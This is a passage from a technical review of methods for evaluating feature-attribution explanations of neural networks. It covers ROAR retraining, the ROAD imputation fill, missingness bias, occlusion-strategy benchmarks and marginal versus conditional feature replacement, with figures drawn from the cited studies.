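Gradient-based methods give a pixel a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. ROAR deletes the highest scores first, so the most negative pixels stay until the end. On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%, while random deletion lowered it to 38.12%. The strongly negative pixels that remained, or the pattern in which they remained, must have been very informative. Hooker and colleagues remarked that the size of a score may matter more than its sign.

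Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of ROAR's main finding to how deletion affects features that two classes share. Suppose stripes occur in photographs of both tigers and zebras, but are stronger evidence for a zebra. The stripes get positive scores in the zebra photographs, where ROAR deletes them, and negative scores in the tiger photographs, where they remain. A model trained on the result can learn that stripes mean tiger. Deletion has made the stripes a better clue to the label, so accuracy stays high even if the scores were correct.

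Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random result on three small image datasets. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and retrained the model, accuracy was 79.54% for integrated gradients and 63.34% for random deletion. Lower accuracy is better in that test. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels, where higher accuracy is better, integrated gradients reached 83.86%, and it ranked first on all three datasets. They dispute the earlier dismissal of keep-and-retrain because Hooker and colleagues had compared signed rankings with squared ones.

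The sign problem is real, but Cai and colleagues' case for their alternative is partly circular. They expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would do best, and they treat the fact that it did as evidence that the test works. More reassuringly, their preferred method can also do badly on the test. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random under a variant of their procedure that fine-tunes only the network's final classification layer, using a tenth of the training images. This variant runs about 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain and stays much closer to the model being explained.

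### A test of a different model

Staying close to the original model matters because full retraining replaces it. One reviewer of the 2019 version, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raised this point in the reviews that NeurIPS published. People use heatmaps to find out how the model they have makes its decisions, but ROAR measures the accuracy of many other models.

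The reviewer gave the example of a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits, each with a mark in the corner that gives away the answer. The classifier uses only the mark, so a faithful heatmap highlights the corner. ROAR deletes the corner and trains a new model, which learns to read the digit, so accuracy stays high. A heatmap that also highlighted the digit would get a better ROAR score, although the original classifier never used the digit. This is a serious failing because one of the main reasons people want explanations is to find out whether a model relies on such marks.

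*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for attribution methods, describes ROAR as mainly indicating how well a method finds the dataset's key features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) adds that ROAR concerns the model's overall accuracy, not any single prediction. Hooker and colleagues reported that independent training runs gave nearly identical accuracies, so their results don't depend on chance variation in a single run. But two networks can be equally accurate while using different pixels. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* proposes an alternative, training one model on incomplete inputs from the start and explaining that model.

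### Features that stand in for each other

Redundant features can make the test misleading even if the new model resembles the old one. Hooker and colleagues discuss a case in which the label is positive if either of two features, $A$ or $D$, is present, and the model has learned to check only one of them, say $A$. The correct explanation ranks $A$ first, but deleting $A$ may barely reduce accuracy because the new model can use $D$ instead. A random ranking may put both features near the top, so that both are deleted early, and score better than the correct one.

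They replied that this affects models that ignore some of their inputs, not deep networks, in which every input can contribute. For the affected models, they suggested recomputing the explanation after each round of retraining, but they considered this unnecessary for their own experiments, which were also too large for it. The reply is not very convincing, because their network scored 63.53% on a random tenth of the pixels, which means the images are highly redundant, and they suggested that many inputs were probably redundant. High accuracy after retraining could therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the information also exists elsewhere in the image. A clear fall in accuracy is more informative, because it means the deleted pixels contained something that the rest could not replace.

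Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) carried out the suggestion for text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the explanation ranks "great" first, ordinary ROAR masks that word, and the new model can rely on "liked". Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of words, trains a new model, and uses a new explanation from this model to choose the next 10% to mask. If the explanation method is faithful, it should now rank "liked" first, so that word is masked in the next round.

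They checked this on the 16-feature dataset, using the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Ordinary ROAR gave a worse curve than the correct ranking, while recursive ROAR matched the correct ranking's curve exactly. On a highly repetitive medical dataset, only the recursive version showed that gradients were better than random. Across eight text datasets and two kinds of network, no explanation method was consistently best. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth it.

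So the finding that basic methods are no better than chance does not hold for text in general. But Recursive ROAR also replaces the original model more thoroughly, because after the first round the rankings describe the retrained models instead.

Hama and colleagues ran ordinary ROAR on a table of house prices and a table of particle collisions. They compared integrated gradients with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The error rose almost linearly as they removed features, so removing the features ranked as important raised it about as much as removing the others. Both methods had done well on deletion and insertion tests with the original model. Hama and colleagues could not tell whether the methods had failed or whether the columns could replace one another.

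### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

Another reviewer in 2019 suspected that ROAR might favour coarse heatmaps over fine-grained ones, and asked for an experiment. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), a revision of work from 2023, presents an argument and experiments on this point.

The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. Let $A$ be a heatmap for an image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the model and the explanation method that produced it. Now alter the heatmap by some fixed recipe that uses neither the image nor the model, such as blurring, and call the result $\tilde{A}$. Then

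$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The blurred heatmap reveals at most as much about the model as the original did. If blurring nevertheless improves the ROAR score, the improvement can't come from extra information about the model.

Song and colleagues prove with a two-pixel image that this can happen. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The heatmap ranks either the first or the second pixel highest, depending on $Z$, and ROAR deletes the highest-ranked one. When it deletes the second pixel, a model can still read the label from the first. Now suppose a recipe changes every heatmap to rank the first pixel highest. The heatmap then contains no information about $Z$, but the score improves because ROAR always deletes the pixel that determines the label. The recipe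 works only because it happens to favour the right pixel. Only experiments can show how common this problem is.

They therefore took seven attribution maps and two controls, and either blurred each one or replaced every value with the largest in its neighbourhood. Testing these on three image datasets at three deletion levels gave 81 comparisons for each method. Blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of them, and taking the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse. Even without processing, smoother masks went with lower accuracy after retraining, and a linear fit accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation. Under ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 76.

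These counts aren't conclusive on their own. Some of the differences were small, and the inequality limits the information in a heatmap, not the accuracy of its ranking. Averaging ten readings from a noisy thermometer adds no information, but it gives a better estimate of the temperature. Gradient heatmaps are also noisy, so blurring may make them more accurate, in which case their better ROAR scores would be correct.

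A simpler experiment avoids this difficulty. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared two random masks. One deletes scattered pixels, and the other deletes a single rectangle with the same total area. Neither depends on the model. These are the accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
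| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Deleting a rectangle lowers accuracy far more than deleting scattered pixels, because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large hole. Scattered random deletion is therefore an unfair control for any method that deletes connected regions. This probably explains part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects.

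Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. On Birdsnap, deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to guided backpropagation, lowered accuracy from 66.65% to 38.80%. Deleting a random rectangle of the same size left accuracy on CUB-200 at 65.9%. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training procedures differ, but the method does seem to find the bird. At 90% deletion, the two accuracies are almost the same, 5.2% and 5.3%, so a good score at that level shows very little.

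Song and colleagues would keep ROAR, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the scores and not ranking methods by ROAR alone. They presented the 2026 version at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies circuits, and warned that biased benchmarks could distort later conclusions about a network's internals, though their experiments cover only images.

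### ROAR in 2025 and 2026

The computation needed for retraining has limited the use of ROAR from the beginning. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, evaluated a new method with an ordinary deletion test on ImageNet but used ROAR only on Birdsnap and CIFAR-10. Researchers have since applied it to text, graphs and time series, and Song and colleagues cite a study of vision transformers that used it in 2025.

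*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes ROAR as useful for benchmarking explanation methods, but not as a direct check on the explanation of a particular prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR can rank methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first, as happened in the original experiments. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) sets out a common formula for a broad class of faithfulness tests but excludes ROAR because it changes the model as well as the input.

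## Filling in deleted pixels without retraining

ROAR takes a lot of compute, and it measures new models instead of the one being explained. Other researchers avoided retraining by keeping the original network and changing what replaced the deleted pixels. If the filled image was similar enough to the network's training images, the score would fall only when the deletion removed something the network relied on.

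### Removal metrics disagree with each other

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked removal metrics the way psychologists check their tests. If several examiners use the same test and reach different rankings, the test is unreliable, and an unreliable test can't be valid. In their version, each image takes the place of an examiner and yields a ranking of the explanation methods.

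They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and compared four explanation methods with the Sobel edge filter. They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of 10,000 test images and filled the gaps with either the dataset mean or random colours. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, the top method depended on the fill. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, ranked first with the mean, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed. The edge filter was among the best methods, and gradient × input ranked last.

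Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, edge-like heatmaps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas with the mean removes little that the network uses. Painting the mean along an edge changes its contrast but doesn't remove it, so the same heatmaps do badly when the most relevant pixels are removed first. Second, SHAP and gradient × input produce negative scores, so "least relevant first" starts with the pixels that count most strongly against the predicted class. Both methods did worse than random in this order, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower. On most of the other images, confidence was already above 0.99, so removing contrary evidence could hardly raise it.

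They used Krippendorff's α to measure how well the rankings of methods agreed between images. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, which dropped to 0.37 without the edge filter. The average scores had very narrow error bars because there were so many images, but a method with a clearly better average could still give a worse explanation of the next image.

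Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. The problem remains in 2026, when *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists several ways of measuring faithfulness that are not equivalent. One of them checks whether the scores add up to the total change in the model's output, a test that some methods pass automatically because of how they are built.

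### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trace part of the disagreement to the mask, meaning the pattern of deleted pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, they write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the image after filling, and split the result of a removal test with retraining into three terms:

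$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(x'; C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M; C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M; C \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

The left side is how much the filled image reveals about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. Feature information is what the surviving pixels add for someone who already knows the mask, and is the only part the test is meant to measure. Mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still reveal to someone who had already seen the filled image. With a flat grey fill, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the mitigator is zero and nothing offsets the mask information.

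Suppose a classifier labels pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap highlights the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The retrained model can still label the picture correctly from the position of the grey, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the heatmap a bad score. The keep-and-retrain test can make the opposite error. A useless heatmap that deletes pixels from the top for one class and from the bottom for the other would get a perfect score.

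To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, very small network could pick out the grey pixels in a filled image with almost no errors, so a retrained model can easily recover the mask. These results don't prove that retrained models rely on the mask, but such reliance would explain why ordinary SmoothGrad looked so bad under ROAR.

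### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

Their remedy is a fill that hides the mask. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

The weights add up to 1. If some neighbours are also missing, their equations are linked and have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then makes it harder for a model to learn the rule.

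For example, take a vertical edge where every pixel on the left has the value 0.2 and every pixel on the right has 0.8. Delete two adjacent pixels, $a$ just to the left of the edge and $b$ just to the right. Then

$$a = \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + b}{6} + \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8}{12},$$

$$b = \frac{0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + a}{6} + \frac{0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2}{12},$$

which gives $a \approx 0.37$ and $b \approx 0.63$. The gap no longer stands out, but the edge is still there in a softer form. A good fill restores some of the evidence that the test was supposed to delete. The score then measures only what the network can't get from the surrounding pixels.

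ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses this fill with the original network, without retraining. Rong and colleagues evaluated it by ranking eight explanation methods in different ways and correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. They emphasise the CIFAR-10 results and report those for the larger photographs of Food-101 in an appendix.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean fill | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, mean fill | Food-101, linear fill |
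|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most vs least relevant first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The bottom two rows show the more robust result. With the linear fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking on either dataset, so researchers can skip it. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one explanation method, about 99% less time than the 3,903 seconds ROAR took.

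The second row, which shows whether ROAD's two removal orders agree without retraining, is less encouraging. They agree on CIFAR-10, but on Food-101 the correlation is −0.03, worse than with the mean fill. Rong and colleagues say the methods' curves on Food-101 were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. They also argue that the two orders needn't agree perfectly, because a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

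Mask leakage can't be the whole cause of the disagreement, because a network has to learn what the masks mean before it can use them, and the original network never trained on any. The improvement on CIFAR-10 without retraining probably comes from images that look less strange. But looking natural isn't enough to make the two orders agree. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images. Its fills hid the mask even better than the linear ones, but without retraining the correlation between the two orders was −0.07 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Food-101. The generator also invented details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

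A similar ranking also doesn't mean a similar accuracy. When the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were deleted and replaced using the mean fill, the original CIFAR-10 network was 14.7% accurate and a retrained one was 75.0% accurate. With the linear fill, the figures were 45.6% and 67.5%. The linear fill reduced the gap from about 60 percentage points to about 22, which is still large, so although ROAD can replace ROAR for comparing explanation methods, it can't for measuring how much information a deletion destroyed. Like ROAR, ROAD tends to favour blurred heatmaps.

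### Missingness bias

Unfamiliar images can bias a network towards certain classes as well as make it less accurate. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photographs with some square patches painted black. Its answers shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares, which looks a bit like a crossword.

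The bias appeared even when they removed the least relevant patches first. After they had hidden a quarter of the image, most of the network's answers had little to do with the original subject. A deletion curve for such a network would fall steeply however the heatmap ranked the pixels.

Vision transformers offer another way to remove patches, one that needs no fill. A convolutional network like ResNet slides filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token that includes its position. Attention works with any number of tokens, so one can leave out the tokens for the deleted patches and run the network on the rest. With this method, a small vision transformer called the damaged flatworm either a flatworm or a sea slug, and it usually kept its original answer even when large parts of an image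 were missing.

Jain and colleagues then checked whether the bias affects removal tests. For both the ResNet and the transformer, they took LIME explanations of the network itself, of a second copy from a separate training run, and of the other type of network, plus random explanations. They deleted the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, the rate was about the same for all four sets, so the test couldn't distinguish an explanation of the network from a random one. On the transformer, deleting patches changed the prediction most often with the network's own explanations, less often with those of its second copy, and rarely with the other two, which is the order a valid test should produce.

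That result is stronger evidence than the other finding, that LIME explanations of the ResNet changed with the fill colour while those of the transformer didn't. The transformer's explanations couldn't change with the fill colour, because its missing patches are left out rather than filled. The transformer was also trained on complete sets of patches, so a partial set is new to it, but it seems to work well enough on one. Training the ResNet on images with missing patches removed most of the bias too, but that produces a different network from the one being explained.

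### Forty occlusion strategies

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the removal procedure can change the ranking of explanation methods. They combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 occlusion strategies, and used each to rank several standard methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The strategies produced 17 different rankings with the most relevant patches removed first, and 23 with the least relevant removed first. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone promoting a method could choose a strategy under which it ranks first.

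To judge the strategies themselves, they hide random patches and record the average probability that the network still gives to its original class. They call this the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score and treat a high value as a sign of a reliable strategy. Several of their comparisons say something about what makes an image strange to a network:

- Patches from other photographs are natural in themselves, but they scored badly because they contradict the rest of the image.
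- Two networks with the same design reacted very differently to grey patches. The one with more elaborate training remained confident in the right class even when grey covered much of the image, so a person can't tell by looking whether an image is unfamiliar to a given network.
- Infilling with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored highest. On a vision transformer, its effect closely matched that of dropping tokens, both in the output and in the hidden activations.

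The match between diffusion and token dropping is encouraging because the two methods work in completely different ways. If either had large side effects of its own, they probably wouldn't agree. The R-OMS score is less convincing as a measure of reliability. It falls both when an image looks strange and when information disappears, the two causes that all these repairs are meant to separate, so a fill that rebuilt the hidden object would get an excellent score.

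Their fix for the rankings doesn't depend on this score. Blücher and colleagues noticed that each removal order leaves a different amount of room for a good explanation to stand out. If a harsh fill ruins the prediction after a few random patches, removing the most relevant ones first can't do much worse. If a gentle fill leaves the prediction intact, removing the least relevant ones first can't do much better. They therefore use the area between the two curves, the symmetric relevance gain:

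$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most relevant first}}.$$

In the earlier example with four regions, the two areas were 0.625 and 0.375, so the SRG is 0.25. A random ranking gets 0 on average with any fill.

With the SRG, the 40 strategies produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in how they placed neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across strategies was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two orders separately. The SRG is therefore a useful repair that takes little compute, since it works with simple fills. But, as Tomsett and colleagues warned, a reliable metric isn't necessarily a valid one. Subtracting the curves cancels damage that is the same in both orders, but not damage that depends on the shape of the deleted region, and the most and least relevant pixels often form very different shapes.

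Blücher and colleagues also returned to the circularity that Covert and colleagues had found with handwritten digits. Shapley-value explanations did best when they used the same fill as the metric, but the advantage was modest. Their SRG was 0.47 with a matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, still ahead of LRP at 0.35, so the match doesn't always determine which method scores best. The circularity remains a concern for text, where *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that the Value Zeroing method should in theory get the best possible deletion score, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. The paper counts changed predictions instead of changes in probability, which may weaken this advantage but doesn't remove it.

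### Putting a limit on the artefact

Instead of looking for a harmless fill, Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimate how much harm the fill does. Let $F$ be the loss of accuracy from deleting the most relevant pixels first, measured as the area above the curve, and let $U$ be the same for the least relevant first. Each is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

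$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A.$$

Only the totals are measurable. To learn about the parts, they repeat the test with each image's mask applied to a different, randomly chosen image, which gives the totals $F^s$ and $U^s$. A borrowed mask contains no information about which pixels matter in its new image, so both orders should destroy about the same amount of information. If the artefacts are as strong as before, the difference between the totals comes from artefacts alone:

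$$F^s - U^s \approx F_A - U_A.$$

Since $U_A$ can't be larger than $U$, it follows that

$$F_A \le \delta = U + F^s - U^s,$$

and the information loss $F_I$ must lie between $F - \delta$ and $F$.

They applied this to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using heavy blur as the fill and deleting up to 20% of the pixels. The areas below are multiplied by 100.

| Ranking | Total loss $F$ | Largest possible artefact $\delta$ | Range for the information loss |
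|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

None of the ranges overlap, so artefacts can't account for the ranking if the assumptions hold. A borrowed mask probably does hit some important pixels, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. This is less risky than it looks, since it would make $\delta$ too large and the ranges too wide. The assumption that artefacts are equally strong is more doubtful, because a blurred patch that follows the outline of a dog may affect a picture of that dog differently from a picture of a bus. The method also needs a fairly gentle fill, because a large $U$ would make the ranges too wide to be useful.

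The table contradicts ROAR, in which ordinary SmoothGrad mostly did no better than a single heatmap. ROAD's results on CIFAR-10 also contradict ROAR, because SmoothGrad was the best of the four variants of integrated gradients in both removal orders. The agreement between two different repairs makes it more likely that ROAR's poor result for SmoothGrad came from mask leakage.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

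Newer findings cast doubt on SmoothGrad's success. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, compared deletion, blur and mean fills on several image classifiers and found that these often couldn't distinguish real heatmaps from random ones. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with all three. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this is because its heatmaps are scattered over the image, and scattered holes are especially likely to disrupt a network's predictions.

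Their alternative uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the most relevant patches as the classifier's second choice. If the classifier's top prediction for a picture is "cat" and its second is "dog", the generator paints a dog into the patches that the heatmap marks as relevant. The explanation scores only if the prediction changes to "dog", so a change to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. This test favours Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, over SmoothGrad.

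It guards against missingness bias, but it measures more than removal because the generator adds evidence for a dog as well as covering the evidence for a cat. If the generator painted a convincing dog on an empty patch of lawn, the heatmap would get credit for highlighting the lawn. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the generator often just adds a new object above 50%, and they stop at that point. They also weight each success by how the new heatmap compares with the old one, but both heatmaps come from the method under test. The generator can't draw some ImageNet classes and handles isolated pixels poorly, so they exclude those classes and work with patches. Using patches may put finely scattered heatmaps like SmoothGrad's at a disadvantage. The metric's rankings matched people's preferences better than those of older metrics, but that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

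Infilling also depends heavily on the generator. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tried four generators for explaining a seal detector. Two often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and a third was inconsistent. The paper chose Stable Diffusion after a visual review. Blücher and colleagues' grey patches are a reason for caution about judging fills by eye, since a fill that looks natural to a person may still be out of distribution for the network.

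Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the output without changing the fill or the network. They found missingness bias in a vision transformer for brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. So a transformer can still be biased when patches are painted black instead of dropped. Built-in support for missing data can also increase the bias, as it did on two medical datasets with XGBoost, a widely used method for tables that accepts missing values.

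Their correction, MCal, replaces the network's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, which takes only six numbers for a model with two classes. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer for a damaged input matches the network's original answer for the intact one, and they recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features. Across images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. Filling with a mean or deleting words gave inconsistent results.

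The success of such a small correction suggests that much of the bias is a simple tilt towards certain classes. But the measure of bias compares only how often the model predicts each class on damaged and intact inputs, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this by showing that accuracy on damaged inputs also improved. Their evidence that the explanations improved is weaker. LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores after the correction, but a model scores well on sufficiency by keeping its original answer when most of the input is missing, and MCal trains it to do that even when the missing part contained the tumour.

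## Does a fixed model need familiar inputs?

Retraining, infilling and output correction all rest on the disputable assumption that unfamiliar inputs spoil a removal test. A trained network is a fixed function that returns a definite output for a photograph covered in grey squares, just as it does for an ordinary one. Hase, Xie and Bansal make this point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The argument behind ROAR is that nobody can tell whether a score fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. They reply that nothing is ambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed that model's prediction. Training on images with grey squares might have led to a different prediction, but it would also have produced a different model.

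That is right about the total effect of the replacement, but people usually want to know only the effect of the removal. Painting a dog grey removes the dog but also adds grey, so even with a fixed model, either change could affect the output. A researcher can investigate this by trying another fill or by painting the same grey over an empty patch of lawn. Hase and colleagues still see a problem with unfamiliar inputs, but they think the case against them needs a better argument, and they offer one.

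### Two features that always agree

Much of this dispute has been about tables of data, where it becomes a choice between two kinds of replacement. Marginal replacement draws the missing value from the whole dataset, and conditional replacement draws one that fits the features that remain. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a model with two inputs that always agree: in half the data both are 0, and in the other half both are 1. The model returns the first input and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. When both inputs are 1, removing them gives these average outputs:

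| Inputs kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Marginal replacement describes this model correctly. Removing $x_2$ never changes the output, and the Shapley values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With conditional replacement, $x_1$ can be inferred from $x_2$, so each input gets a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the model ignores $x_2$. A simple deletion test with conditional replacement does even worse, because deleting $x_1$, the only input the model uses, changes nothing. Realistic infilling for images is an attempt at conditional replacement, so it can fail in the same way.

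Marginal replacement requires running the model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as the pair (0, 1), which we need to get the 0.5 in the third row. That does no harm here because we know the formula. But suppose a network had learned from these data. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ all fit the data perfectly and differ only on pairs that never occur, yet marginal replacement would explain each of them differently. The explanation would therefore depend on the network's outputs for pairs that aren't in the data.

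### The case for changing inputs by hand

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is nevertheless the right choice. They distinguish between a feature of the world, such as a person's weight, and the number that someone enters into the model. In the world, weight and height vary together. In the computer, anyone can change one number and leave the other alone. Asking how the output depends on an input means asking what happens after such a change, which causal theory writes with the *do* operator:

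$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, $X_T$ are the inputs we hold fixed, and $X_{\bar T}$ are the remaining inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. Conditional replacement describes what we would expect after only observing some of the inputs, and observing $x_2$ also tells us about $x_1$. With the causal version, we also don't need to know how the real features influence one another.

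SHAP originally defined importance with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement was in fact correct, and that attempts to improve SHAP by making it more conditional are a mistake.

They tested this on linear models, where the correct attribution of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal replacement came closer to the correct values, both on simulated data and on motion readings from smartphones. But linear models are the easiest case for marginal replacement because they have the same slope everywhere. Their behaviour on ordinary inputs therefore determines their behaviour on impossible ones, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

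### Behaviour that no data shaped

More flexible models can behave very differently, as *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Giles Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows for permutation tests. (Sara Hooker, of the ROAR papers, is a different researcher.) If a model takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling the pregnancy column tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the correct order of importance is known. When the features were independent, the rankings from random forests, neural networks and linear models were all correct. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. In the forests and neural networks, these two now ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The rankings from the linear models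 were still correct, so the errors came from the combination of correlated features and a flexible model.

A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated, so nearly all the data lie along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, a random forest learns not to use $x_2$. In the empty corners, each tree predicts an average of data from one end of the diagonal or the other, and the forest's predictions vary with $x_2$. Shuffling moves many test points into those corners, so $x_2$ looks important. Neural networks fail differently; when Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, the networks' predictions differed sharply from one another away from the diagonal.

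But the permutation score isn't obviously wrong here. Hooker and Mentch compare it with the formula that generated the data, but the forest doesn't follow that formula in the corners, where its output does depend on $x_2$. The score is informative for someone who wants to know how the forest would respond to any possible input, but misleading for someone who wants to know how it handles the inputs it actually receives.

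Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives such as conditional permutation or training a new model without the feature. In their simulations, these methods agreed on the order of importance, but all scored correlated features as less important than their weights warranted, because each feature can partly replace the other.

The argument continues. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call ordinary permutation flawed because it can produce records of people who finished high school before they were born. One of their methods transforms each feature to follow a normal distribution, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors, and then converts back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning their dependence has the same form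 as in a multivariate normal distribution. Real data may not meet this condition.

Their mathematics also suggests that the two sides are measuring different things. For a perfect predictor and squared error, permutation importance equals

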